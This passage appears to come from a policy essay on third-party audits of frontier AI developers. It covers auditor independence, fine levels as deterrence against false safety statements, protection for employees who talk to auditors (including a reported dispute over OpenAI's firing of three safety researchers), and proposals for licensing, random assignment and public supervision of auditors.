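Illinois addresses the auditor's independence more directly than the accord. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so a firm that reports several breaches will get its full fee this year and may lose the contract next year. Gujarat's old system had the same gap, despite its certificates and limits on repeat audits.

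In Europe, providers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. According to Koivula and Tlaie, the code specifies when providers need independent assessments. Article 101 of the Act lets the European Commission fine providers, including for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

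The American fines are small by comparison. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If releasing a month early is worth $10 million to Alder, then by the deterrence formula given earlier, a $1 million fine makes cheating unprofitable only if the chance of detection exceeds 91%, and a $3 million fine only if it exceeds 77%. A court might count each false clause as a separate violation, which would raise the total, but Alder could hardly predict whether it would. Bad publicity and lost customers may well worry Alder more than the fine.

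### Protecting the people who talk to auditors

Penalties matter only if someone discovers the false statement, and for some of Alder's omissions the only evidence may be an employee's memory. California's law bans retaliation against employees who report safety concerns or violations. It also requires large developers to tell staff about their rights and provide an anonymous reporting channel. In Illinois, developers can't use policies or contracts to stop covered employees from disclosing violations of the law.

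A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the company really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied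 that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude they could be next.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It says an internal investigation confirmed that all three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI also said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter.

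OpenAI hasn't published the evidence behind its accusation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can legitimately dismiss an employee for sharing secrets without permission, and confidentiality may prevent it from giving details. But even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking to auditors if they don't know what their colleague did wrong.

Whistleblower laws may not adequately protect employees who answer an auditor's questions, because the laws protect people who report a danger or a breach, and answering questions may not count as reporting. Before an audit begins, the developer and the auditor could agree in writing on what staff may share. The developer could also promise to give the auditor written reasons if it dismisses or reassigns anyone the auditor has interviewed. Koivula and Tlaie add that assessors need a protected channel for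 reporting interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate.

### Who should appoint and supervise auditors

*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposes that the government set safety standards and license private expert organisations to test whether models meet them. These verifiers would also check what developers say about their models. Developers would earn a trusted label and more legal certainty. Fathom argues that government can't keep up with the technology and that companies can't grade their own work.

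In June 2026, two members of Congress released a discussion draft that would have used such verifiers to monitor frontier models for catastrophic risk. Anthropic has called for licensing, pooled funding and measures to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. OpenAI's proposal would let developers hire their own auditors, which Fathom considers the weakest version.

Scholl objects that verifiers in a competitive market will do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price. A government licence wouldn't prevent this, because the credit rating agencies had government certification too. Customers may not demand strict checks either. Someone buying a building wants it to survive a fire, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who never bought it. Assigning verifiers at random would remove the incentive to please developers, but Scholl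 argues it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve testing.

Fathom concedes part of this, since it wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and says a competitive market fits the voluntary checks better. The Gujarat results are a stronger reply, because auditors there couldn't compete for plants under the new system but could still earn more by measuring accurately. Random assignment is therefore compatible with competition if a central fund pays auditors for quality.

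Paying auditors for accuracy works only if someone can quickly find out who was accurate. An engineer could check a pollution reading within two weeks, but a verdict that a model poses little catastrophic risk might not be proved wrong for years, if ever. Accuracy pay therefore suits checks of past events, such as whether Alder ran 10,000 training steps, better than it suits forecasts.

Government evaluators would have no client to lose, and a law could give them access that companies now grant voluntarily. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists a proposal for a government body to assess and approve AI systems before release. However, governments may struggle to hire enough experts, and public inspectors can also fail. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections didn't seem to be enforcing pollution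 limits. An evaluator that answers to politicians may also get little support from a president who thinks AI companies should police themselves.

These are good arguments against relying on government for every audit, but they don't rule out a smaller role. A public team that repeats a fifth of the private auditors' work would need far fewer experts and would give the private auditors a reason to be careful.

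Another option is a supervisor of auditors, like the PCAOB in American finance, which decides who may audit listed companies, investigates poor work and imposes fines. California has taken a step in this direction with two new laws, which Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes. One is to develop standards for verifiers, and the other is to create a state register of AI auditors. Only registered auditors will be able to sell AI audits in the state. Virginia is studying a licensing system.

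Under supervision alone, the developer still pays the auditor. The law that created the PCAOB to supervise auditors left companies paying them, and Congress declined to make companies change auditors regularly, even though three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of doing so. A supervisor may also hesitate to ban an AI auditor if only two others can do the work. It could instead fine the auditor, make it repeat the audit at its own expense or bar it from one client.

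A supervisor would be more useful if it also appointed the auditors and paid them from a levy on developers. Private firms would still do most of the auditing, and a public team could recheck their work. Enforcing this would take legislation, but the six companies that signed the accord could try part of it now. They have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, and nothing in the accord prevents them from letting an independent body choose the auditors.
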